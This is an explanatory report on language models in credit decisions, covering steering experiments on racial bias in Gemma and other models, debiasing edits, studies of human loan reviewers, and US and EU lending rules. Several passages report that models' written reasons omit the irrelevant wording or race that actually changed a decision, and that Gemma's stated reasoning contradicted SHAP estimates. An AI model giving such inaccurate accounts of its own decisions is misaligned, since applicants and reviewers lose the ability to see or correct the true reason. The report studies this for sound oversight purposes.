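The researchers took 32 applications with white names that the model had approved and pushed the model's internal state toward its state for Black names. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest push turned almost all of the approvals into denials. In the late layers, the push had little effect, even though the difference between the two states was largest there. But when the researchers added the difference from a late layer at layer 24, it reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the late layers still carry information that could affect the decision, and that the model has learned to ignore it there. A strength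 of 10 can still be a very large push, however, because it multiplies a late-layer difference that is much larger to begin with.

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The internal differences were much smaller, and adding them reversed far fewer approvals. This suggests that the original result reflects race and not just the names' different letters. The test isn't conclusive, because the smaller differences were multiplied by the same number and so changed the model's internal state less. Scaling them to the size of the original differences would make the comparison stricter.

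The effect was also asymmetric. Pushing denied applications with Black names toward white names rarely produced approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a directional bias, which a test of decisions alone could not reveal. But pushing denied applications with white names toward Black names rarely produced approvals either, so part of the asymmetry may arise because denials are harder to reverse.

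Two other models gave different results. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B also made nearly equal decisions and had a growing internal difference, but the push worked best on applications with Black names. Llama 3.1 8B made equal decisions and had a growing difference too, but Tripathy and Buckmann could not reproduce the reversals. Strong pushes made it incoherent, and it put less than half of its probability on the two permitted answers. The researchers suspect the model's small size is the reason, and don't treat the failure as a sign that Llama is more robust.

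They also found that the equal treatment in Gemma was fragile and that deliberate changes to its instructions or training could undo it.

### Does amplification matter in ordinary use?

The strongest intervention multiplied the internal difference by 40, which does not happen in ordinary use. At the sensitive layers, the normal difference is about 1% of the size of the full internal state, so multiplying it by 40 adds a signal about 40% as large as the state. All 1,500 pairs already contained the difference at its normal strength, where it had no detectable effect on the approval rate. The experiment is therefore not evidence that Gemma treats applicants with Black names worse when a lender uses it normally.

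Some internal difference between applicants is also unavoidable, because a model must distinguish their names to repeat them correctly. A useful comparison would amplify the signal for something plainly irrelevant, such as a football club, to the same size. If that reversed as many approvals, the result would reflect the strength of the amplification more than race.

Still, the reversals are a reason not to assume that Gemma's decisions will stay equal. They show that Gemma can turn a signal linked to race into a denial, so its decisions stay equal only if the signal stays weak or later layers ignore it. A new prompt, a supplier's update or further training on a lender's own loans might strengthen the signal or cause later layers to use it. Karvonen and Marks observed something similar under ordinary conditions when a company description brought back racial gaps in hiring, including in Gemma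 3 12B.

In Tripathy and Buckmann's test, however, pushing Gemma 3 12B toward Black names led to denials, while the same model favoured Black candidates in the hiring test. The tasks differ, but a lender evidently can't use amplification on one task to predict who will benefit on another. At most, amplification can help a lender decide which models to test more often.

### Changing the internal signal

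The same technique can work in reverse, by weakening the signal. Karvonen and Marks first measured how a model's internal state differs between texts about Black and white people, and between texts about men and women. They then moved every new text to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the internal state, u is the direction that separates the groups, v·u measures how far the state lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the groups' averages. If texts with white names average 6 on this measure and texts with Black names average 2, the midpoint is 4. The edit sets the measure to 4 for every text and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. It doesn't require a label for the applicant's group.

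In the hiring tests with realistic detail, this edit reduced gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in all four open models, and usually to less than 1. It also reduced the gaps linked to universities, even though the researchers had found the direction for race using other texts that mentioned no universities. This is evidence that race, and not only prestige, explained those gaps. On a general knowledge test, the edit lowered scores by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, with the largest loss for Gemma 3 12B.

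Cook and Kazinnik tried a related method on mortgages, adding or subtracting a signal for race to bring the interest rates for Black and white applicants closer together. With full financial details and race stated, the average difference fell from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 6.5 to 6.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across all their tests, the average reduction was about a third. In every test, some applicants still got different rates, and in one test with Mistral the number of such applicants rose from 58 to 72 out of 197 even though the average difference shrank.

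Cook and Kazinnik's method would be difficult for a lender to use. It adjusts the applications of only one racial group, so the lender would have to know each applicant's race and process the groups differently, which conflicts with the legal ban on using race in credit decisions. They also chose the strength of the adjustment using the same applications on which they measured the improvement, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

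Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers. Lenders have this access with open models, but usually not with models they use through a provider. Someone must also identify the cue in advance and supply examples of it. This is feasible for race or gender, but a lender can't use either method to remove the effect of a stock phrase in one branch's files if it hasn't noticed the phrase.

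## Can a human reviewer catch the error?

None of these fixes removes every spurious cue, so a lender may rely on a person to catch the remaining errors. EU law requires human oversight of AI in high-risk areas such as lending. At DBS, an AI agent drafts credit memos and a credit manager makes the final decision on the loans. This works only if the reviewer can recognise when a recommendation depends on irrelevant wording.

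The error is hard for a human reviewer to catch because the reviewer sees only one version of the application, while a paired test compares versions with and without the irrelevant wording. The model's written reasoning often doesn't mention that wording and gives another plausible reason instead. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who wrote a casual letter and cites the applicant's debts. The debts are in the file, so checking them won't reveal that the model would have approved the same applicant with a formal letter.

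Overruling the model more often doesn't solve the problem if the reviewer can't tell which refusals the wording caused. Suppose a model refuses 300 applicants, 10 of them only because of their casual tone. A reviewer who overrules 30 refusals at random will, on average, reverse one of those 10 and 29 others.

The reviewer may also react to the same wording as the model does. In a study by Cong and colleagues, adults who read loan requests were more willing to lend when ChatGPT had polished the text. If the reviewer and the model both prefer polished writing, they will tend to agree, and the lender may mistake their agreement for evidence that the decision is correct.

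### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals resist discriminatory advice from AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the first of three stages, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. As borrowers, they received 100 points, worth about €4.30, which grew to 300, and they chose how much to return to the lender. As job applicants, they added up numbers for five minutes.

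The researchers then trained programs that combine many decision trees to predict who would repay well or add numbers quickly. The "fair" programs used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" ones also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

Finally, in the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the same two countries each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third got no AI advice, a third got advice from the fair program and a third from the discriminatory one. The programs graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told the group using the discriminatory program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and this group could see the program's grades for gender and nationality on the screen. The professionals earned more if the person they chose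 repaid more or solved more sums.

Even when the program rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for someone who ignored the grades. This is what we would expect if the advice determined one choice in ten and had no effect on the rest (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55). The professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often.

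This explains why official summaries of the experiment seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals largely ignored the advice, while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. Both are accurate, because the advice had little influence and knowing that it was discriminatory did not reduce that influence.

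Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, but the discriminatory program shifted their choices toward men. The conference paper describes this as discrimination against women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the longer account by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), shows the reversal mainly among male professionals. The discriminatory program also reduced Italian applicants' chances. These findings combine hiring and lending, but bankers who worked without AI showed no clear preference by gender or nationality.

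The professionals had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory program. The table shows the average repayment on a 100-point loan in the banking half of the experiment.

| | No AI | Fair program | Discriminatory program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the program recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the bankers did no better than chance, so they had little useful judgement to set against the advice. The benefit of following the programs is probably smaller than the table shows, because the researchers did not test the programs on a separate group of applicants.

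The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. They rated the two kinds of program as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. How much they said they relied on the advice did not predict how often they followed it. A lender therefore can't rely on its reviewers' own accounts to find out whether they are catching errors.

The experiment tested discrimination between groups of people rather than the effect of stray phrases. The professionals had no letters to read, and the advice did not come from a language model. Their task was easier than looking for a spurious cue in one respect, because the screen showed a grade for the objectionable factor. But they were judging strangers' behaviour in a small-stakes game, and an experienced credit officer with a full file may know much more about what makes a loan risky.

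### What shapes review at German lenders

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how people take part in real decisions on German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The study drew on a roundtable with 13 experts, followed by 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the others included people from a credit bureau, the financial regulator and debt counselling services.

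The lenders' software gives each application a green, red or yellow light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear answer, so a risk analyst reviews the file and can decide largely independently. The software follows written rules and does not use machine learning. Some employees who worked with it still called it AI, and some experts considerably overestimated what it could do.

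Human review helped most clearly with unusual circumstances. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment and would start drawing his pension in ten months. The payment easily covered the gap, but the software would have treated him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled staff processing a home loan by hand for applicants on parental leave because the standard procedure could not handle their situation.

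People also add their own irrelevant reasons. One adviser described colleagues who refuse a sound business customer because the bank once had a default in the same sector. A financial researcher reported that some lenders will reject a loan that looks good on paper if an employee has a bad feeling about it. A reviewer can therefore replace a model's irrelevant cue with one of their own, which will not appear in the model's output.

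Züger and colleagues identify conditions that influence whether reviewers question a recommendation, including how much freedom they have to decide, how well they understand the software, what their bonus depends on and how the lender treats mistakes. A reviewer who fears serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. These findings come from interviews, so they suggest what influences reviewers but don't measure how many errors they catch.

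A warning like the yellow light can also miss spurious cues, because it depends on the software being uncertain, and a language model can give a confident answer that irrelevant wording has changed.

### Loan officers with advice from a language model

The experiment closest to this section's question took place in Egypt. For *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) recruited 720 loan officers from 29 microfinance lenders, which make small loans to people and businesses with little access to banks. The officers judged past business loan applications to which Jung had randomly assigned male or female names. They earned bonuses for approving loans that borrowers had repaid and rejecting ones that had defaulted, and lost money for wrong decisions.

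In the first round, without AI, officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a male name. The gap was 14.7% for defaulted loans but only 1.2% for repaid ones. The officers were mainly too generous to weak applications with male names.

In the second round, some officers received a recommendation and two reasons from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group could only read the advice, while another could also ask the chatbot questions. Both groups judged applications better than officers without AI, but being able to ask questions did not improve their judgments further.

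When the chatbot wrongly recommended approving a loan that later defaulted, officers who could question it asked more questions and disagreed more often if the applicant had a female name than if the name was male. Jung found no such pattern among officers who could only read the advice. Conversation with the model can therefore give reviewers more chances to apply their own bias.

Jung's experiment supports using a language model as an adviser, but it doesn't show that officers can detect a spurious cue. The recommendations stayed the same when the names changed, so the bias came from the officers. The experiment also used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. A planned trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, would train general AI models on a bank's lending records and give the resulting assistant to randomly selected loan officers.

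### Do explanations help?

An explanation can help a reviewer if it reveals a flaw in the recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. They overrode the AI more often when an explanation showed that it had penalised a borrower for being female or non-white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Some apparently preferred not to know why a profitable recommendation favoured one borrower over another.

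Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, ran a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing these factors made evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm more useful, but not much more frequent. Evaluators did best when they overruled the algorithm because its stated factors seemed to contradict each other. This reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad loans, while excessive disagreement made decisions worse. The interview gives no effect sizes.

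Other research is less encouraging. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI security checks, cites evidence that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, and that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. A reviewer with a long queue of files and a well-written reason for each refusal would probably find it hard to question those reasons.

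A fairness explanation may work better than a general one. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports such a benefit among 48 people making parole decisions. However, someone has to define the unfairness before the software can display it, and a lender may not yet know that a stock phrase affects its model.

Explanations also help only if they describe what influenced the decision. AlMarri and colleagues checked this for the three small language models they had given LendingClub data. They used SHAP, a standard method that replaces inputs with typical values to estimate how much each input raises or lowers a prediction. They also asked each model whether each input would help or hurt an application.

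The models' answers about LendingClub's own risk rating matched the SHAP results. All three models also answered that a high debt-to-income ratio reduces the chance of repayment, but for Google's Gemma 2 9B, SHAP suggested that high ratios raised the predicted chance. This contradiction is a reason to doubt Gemma's explanations, but it doesn't prove that Gemma misreported how it made a particular decision, because the researchers asked about each input in general and SHAP gives only estimates.

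Some lenders may instead use a conventional model to make the decision and a language model to explain it. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, using 500 LendingClub loans and 24 inputs. Their conventional models were logistic regression and XGBoost, a decision-tree program like LightGBM. They ranked the inputs by importance for each loan and compared that ranking with three language models' answers.

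When the language models received the correct ranking, they reproduced it in 2,999 of 3,000 answers. In the remaining answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in the name of an input. The models did much worse when they had to identify the four most important inputs themselves. The table shows the average share of the four that they got right, with and without two worked examples in the prompt.

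| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would get 16.7% right on average. Without examples, the language models scored close to chance or below it, even though they were given the applicant's details and the predicted risk. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models relied on general ideas about credit. Such ideas can produce a convincing explanation for almost any decision.

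A lender with a conventional model can avoid this problem by calculating the main factors first and using the language model only to put them into words. The problem is harder to avoid when the language model makes the decision itself. The method used by AlMarri and colleagues takes about 440 model calls per loan, and it covered only standard fields, not a letter. Testing whether the wording of a letter mattered takes fewer calls, because the lender can replace the whole letter with a neutral version and run the model again.

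### A workable review process

None of these studies tested a complete review process for spurious cues. Related research supports some of the five parts of the process below, and the rest are proposals that a lender should test before relying on them.

The reviewer should first record a decision without seeing the model's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces overreliance on AI. Researchers often use the same sequence in experiments, including the loan approval task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), where participants judge an applicant and may then revise their answer after seeing the AI's advice. A further proposal is that the reviewer start with the verified figures and a neutral version of the letter, then read the original, to keep its style from influencing the first judgement.

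The reviewer should next see the model's results for the original and neutral letters side by side, as in this invented example for the van buyer.

| | Original letter | Neutral letter |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| Main reason given | Unstable employment | Low debts and no late payments |

The reviewer would then check whether the letters differ in any relevant fact, because even neutral rewrites sometimes change facts, as Priest found with complaints. If the neutral version left out a recent job loss, the original result may be right. If both letters describe the same job history, the wording probably caused the difference in results. Highlighting the changed words would make this check easier.

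Lu found that evaluators make good use of contradictions, but this supports the comparison only indirectly because those evaluators looked for contradictions within a single explanation. Showing reviewers two results is still a proposal. To test it, the lender should compare reviewers who have the second result with reviewers who don't.

Running each version several times helps separate the effect of wording from noise. If the model approves an application 90% of the time whatever the wording, single runs of the two versions will disagree 18% of the time. The majority decisions from five runs of each will disagree only about 1.7% of the time. Repetition won't give a stable decision on an application that the model approves half the time, but such an application deserves human review anyway.

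The third part is to send every file whose decision flips to an experienced reviewer before the lender tells the applicant the decision. This resembles the German yellow light, although the trigger is different and no one has shown how many errors it would catch. With 100,000 applications a year and a flip rate of 6%, the lender would refer 6,000 files. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, or a little more than one full-time job.

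The referral could influence the reviewer, who may assume that a referred applicant is risky. To prevent this, the lender could mix in a random sample of files whose decisions did not flip, and reveal the comparison only after the reviewer's first decision. The sample would also help find errors that the rerun misses, such as those caused by a cue in another document that affects both versions.

Reviewers also need the authority and time to overrule the model. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions rather than a formality. According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the same guidance, reviewers should be able to act without fear of repercussions. The German interviews support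 this, and participants in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. The lender's written list of irrelevant wording could be part of that guidance.

Pay affects how carefully people review. In the first round of Jung's experiment, higher performance pay made officers spend longer on applications and eliminated the gender gap. But participants in *Preference for Explainable AI* avoided explanations when their pay depended on repayment. A lender that rewards only few defaults would encourage reviewers to refuse too many people, because it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Jung could penalise wrongful refusals because the experiment used past loans with known outcomes.

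A lender could do something similar with seeded test cases, which are invented files placed in the normal queue. The lending policy gives a clear answer for each file. The model's recommendation is wrong in some files because of a known cue and correct in others. Each reviewer's results might look like this.

| | Wrong recommendations overruled | Correct recommendations overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 28 of 40 (70%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
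| Reviewer B | 30 of 40 (75%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |

Reviewer B catches slightly more errors but also overrules most of the correct recommendations, so Reviewer A is much better at telling good advice from bad. A lender that counted only the errors caught would reward the weaker reviewer. With 40 cases, Reviewer A's true rate of catching errors could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, so the lender should combine several months of results before using them to set pay.

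Seeding is a proposal, but it would address a complaint from professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews that they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. The lender should tell reviewers that the queue contains invented test cases, show them their results, and remove those cases from its lending records. If reviewers miss most of the seeded errors even with the neutral rerun on the screen, the lender shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard against spurious cues.

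## What do regulators require of lenders that use these models?

A lender may have no legal duty to look for these errors, even if it knows its reviewers miss them. Courts can enforce statutes and regulations, but guidance only describes practices that a regulator considers sensible, and a lender can depart from it without breaking the law. In the United States, the binding rules on credit decisions are decades older than language models, and most of what federal bank regulators have written about AI is guidance. The European Union has a binding AI law, but its duties for credit scoring do not apply yet.

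### Specific and accurate reasons for denial

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex, age and several other characteristics, and gives refused applicants a right to know why. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. An adverse action notice to a consumer must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or explain how to request them. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask. Stating only that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

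The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, also publishes official interpretations of it. These require the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain why a factor counted against the applicant, but it must disclose every principal reason, even one whose link to credit risk is unclear. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car.

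The duty therefore requires lenders to state their true reasons, even if those reasons are bad. A lender that refused someone for writing casually could comply by listing "style of application letter". If a factor affects the model's decision but its explanation omits it, the lender may fail to comply because it doesn't know to list that factor.

Suppose a model refuses an applicant who has a debt-to-income ratio of 38% and wrote a casual letter. The model's output gives high debt as the reason, and the lender copies this into the notice. In a paired test, the model approves the same applicant with a formal letter, so the notice omitted the letter's tone, which changed the decision. The lender could reply that debt was also a real reason, because the model would have approved a ratio of 12% with either letter. Both claims can be true, since the refusal depended on debt and tone together,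 and Regulation B doesn't explain how to pick the principal reason in such cases. But the lender's position would be weak if the lender approved most other applicants with a ratio of 38%.

For conventional credit scores, the official interpretations suggest a way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. A language model that reads a whole file and returns a decision produces no points for each factor, so the lender has nothing to compare. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, because its answer may leave out the factor that changed the decision, as Arcuschin and colleagues found when that factor was religion.

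Structured extraction makes an accurate notice much easier to write. Under the example points rule described earlier, the van buyer's casual letter earned no points for credit or employment, so the lender can truthfully give those two factors as its reasons. "Unstable employment" may still be a mistake that the letter's tone caused, but the applicant can now see it and object.

When a loan officer uses a model-drafted memo to make a decision, the stated reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed. An officer may refuse a loan because the memo describes cash flow as "adequate", without knowing that a stray phrase led the model to choose that word over "solid". A notice giving the officer's reason would be accurate but would not reveal the model's error.

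### What remains of disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient business justification. If a model quotes a higher rate when the file reads "Race: Black", that may be disparate treatment. A model that favors fluent English does so for every applicant, but this mainly harms people writing in a second language, so it may have a disparate impact.

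On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule removing the effects test, the provision through which Regulation B recognised disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July. The CFPB concluded that the text of the act does not authorise disparate impact claims, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes two other changes, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying and new limits on special-purpose credit programs, which lend to disadvantaged groups. None of the three changes affects the duty to give reasons.

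Disparate impact still applies to some lending. Mondaq advises creditors to keep checking for it, because the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and many state laws still impose liability. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. A model's preference for fluent English could therefore expose a lender to a federal disparate impact claim over a mortgage, but the current Regulation B provides no basis for such a claim over a car loan.

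Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed one in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will run until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). In November, the CFPB told the court that the challenge is largely a policy disagreement (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the other lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

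If the challengers win, lenders may still owe little for decisions they made in the meantime. ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that revived disparate impact claims would therefore mostly concern future conduct, although what counts as good faith is uncertain.

Disparate treatment remains illegal whether it favors or disadvantages minority applicants. A lender whose model approved them more often, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, could face the same legal problem as one whose model approved them less often. It is less clear how courts would treat a difference that nobody at the lender intended or knew about.

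### Model risk guidance that leaves out language models

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should build, test and monitor the models behind their decisions. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

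The guidance covers testing, checks on whether a model's design makes sense, and comparisons of its predictions with actual outcomes. It is not enforceable, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving", and rule-based software that has no statistical or economic theory behind it. As a result, if a bank feeds a language model's rating of management experience into a conventional credit score, the guidance covers the score but not the model that produced the rating. If the bank instead decides who gets a loan by combining a language model's structured extraction with a simple points rule, the guidance seems to cover neither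 the model nor the rule.

Regulators still expect a bank's existing risk management to inform its controls on excluded models, including language models, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). In April, they also planned to request information from the public about banks' use of AI. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many AI concerns by themselves.

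### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, who inspect banks. The accompanying bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework gives examiners 16 areas to consider and four illustrative risk tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors behind the tiers, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how autonomous the system is and how well the bank can explain its output. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the OCC's examples, three of which concern credit.

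| Use of AI | Tier | Usual profile of the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time credit decisions | 1 (critical) | The system acts partly or fully on its own, with a large effect on customers |
| AI-assisted underwriting | 2 (high) | The system acts or strongly influences a decision, while a person monitors it |
| Summarizing documents for credit memos | 3 (moderate) | A person must approve the output before anyone uses it |

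The lower tier for memo summaries makes sense only if the person approving a summary would notice a mistake, such as a missing weakness.

The OCC addresses approval that is only a formality. According to the National Law Review, reviewers need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change an output. Crowell & Moring quotes a warning against reducing their role to "a nominal click". Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that large volumes of approvals can also undermine oversight. A reviewer who sees only one version of a letter could meet all of these conditions and still miss a spurious cue.

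The explainability factor comes closest to addressing influences that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes this factor as whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that is good enough for legal duties such as adverse action notices. However, an examiner could mistake the model's written reasoning for such a rationale even when it omits irrelevant wording that affected the decision.

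The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own systems (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Examiners can formally criticise a bank through a "matter requiring attention". Under standards that took effect on 2 November, this requires an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring. A possible future violation is not enough. A bank would therefore probably avoid formal criticism if its only failing was not testing its model for irrelevant wording, but inaccurate denial notices could count as a violation.

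The OCC (2026) gives several reasons for this approach in the framework. It describes AI as changing quickly and plans regular updates. It wants examiners to use their judgement because banks differ in size and complexity. It considers AI a possible source of existing risks, such as credit and compliance risk, and doesn't want examiners to treat it as a separate category. It expects AI to lower costs and expand access to financial services if controls are adequate. According to Newsroom America, the OCC also wants to apply the same principles to new and traditional technology.

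Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the OCC's AI guidance for banks leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the guidance does not address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a denial can call its processes credible. His colleague Phillip Basil said that the guidance omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent on whether AI is a separate risk category.

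The charge of inconsistency has some support. The OCC does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, meaning how much of it they will accept, but its framework suggests that the board and senior management may set one, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). So the OCC did consider the role of boards, but it left this step optional.

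The complaint about unexplained denials is harder to assess, because binding law already requires lenders to give reasons and the framework can't remove that duty. Better Markets also wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every AI-assisted refusal. The guarantee would add little unless someone checked that the explanations were true, so audits would probably do more to expose models' reliance on spurious cues.

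The framework also covers only banks and savings associations that the OCC supervises. State banks and online lenders without a national charter fall outside it, although the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own AI framework in September 2026. ECOA applies to all of these lenders.

### Credit scoring in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, a binding regulation adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk. The category excludes fraud detection and covers only individuals, so a tool like Erste Bank's policy checker for corporate loans would fall outside it. Lenders may use high-risk systems, but the act places duties on both the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. A lender that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to score borrowers can become the provider, which has heavier duties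 than a deployer.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A lender must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority, and must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Refused applicants can request a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

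These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. Systems in use before then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the decision.

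The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could avoid the rule because it didn't make the final decision, and the lender might not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The ruling suggests that a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely approve a language model's score.

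In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court decided that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

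The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, also limits the information lenders may use. Lenders must assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use sensitive data, such as religion or ethnic origin, or information from social networks. If the assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can request an explanation and a human review.

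### Would these rules require a paired test?

None of them names the paired test as a requirement, but some give lenders a stronger reason to run one than others.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duty to run a paired test |
|---|---|---|
| US notice requirement | Binding | None stated, but the lender must be able to give the true reasons |
| US ban on disparate treatment | Binding | None, though a test that changes names could reveal a violation |
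| US disparate impact rules | Binding for home loans and in many states | None, and a test on one cue does not measure group outcomes |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance that excludes language models | None |
| OCC framework | Guidance for examiners | None |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with credit scoring duties due in December 2027 | Some testing, in a form the provider largely chooses |
| GDPR | Binding | None in general, but explaining one decision may involve a similar comparison |
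| EU consumer credit directive | Binding through national law | None stated, but the assessment must rest on relevant information |

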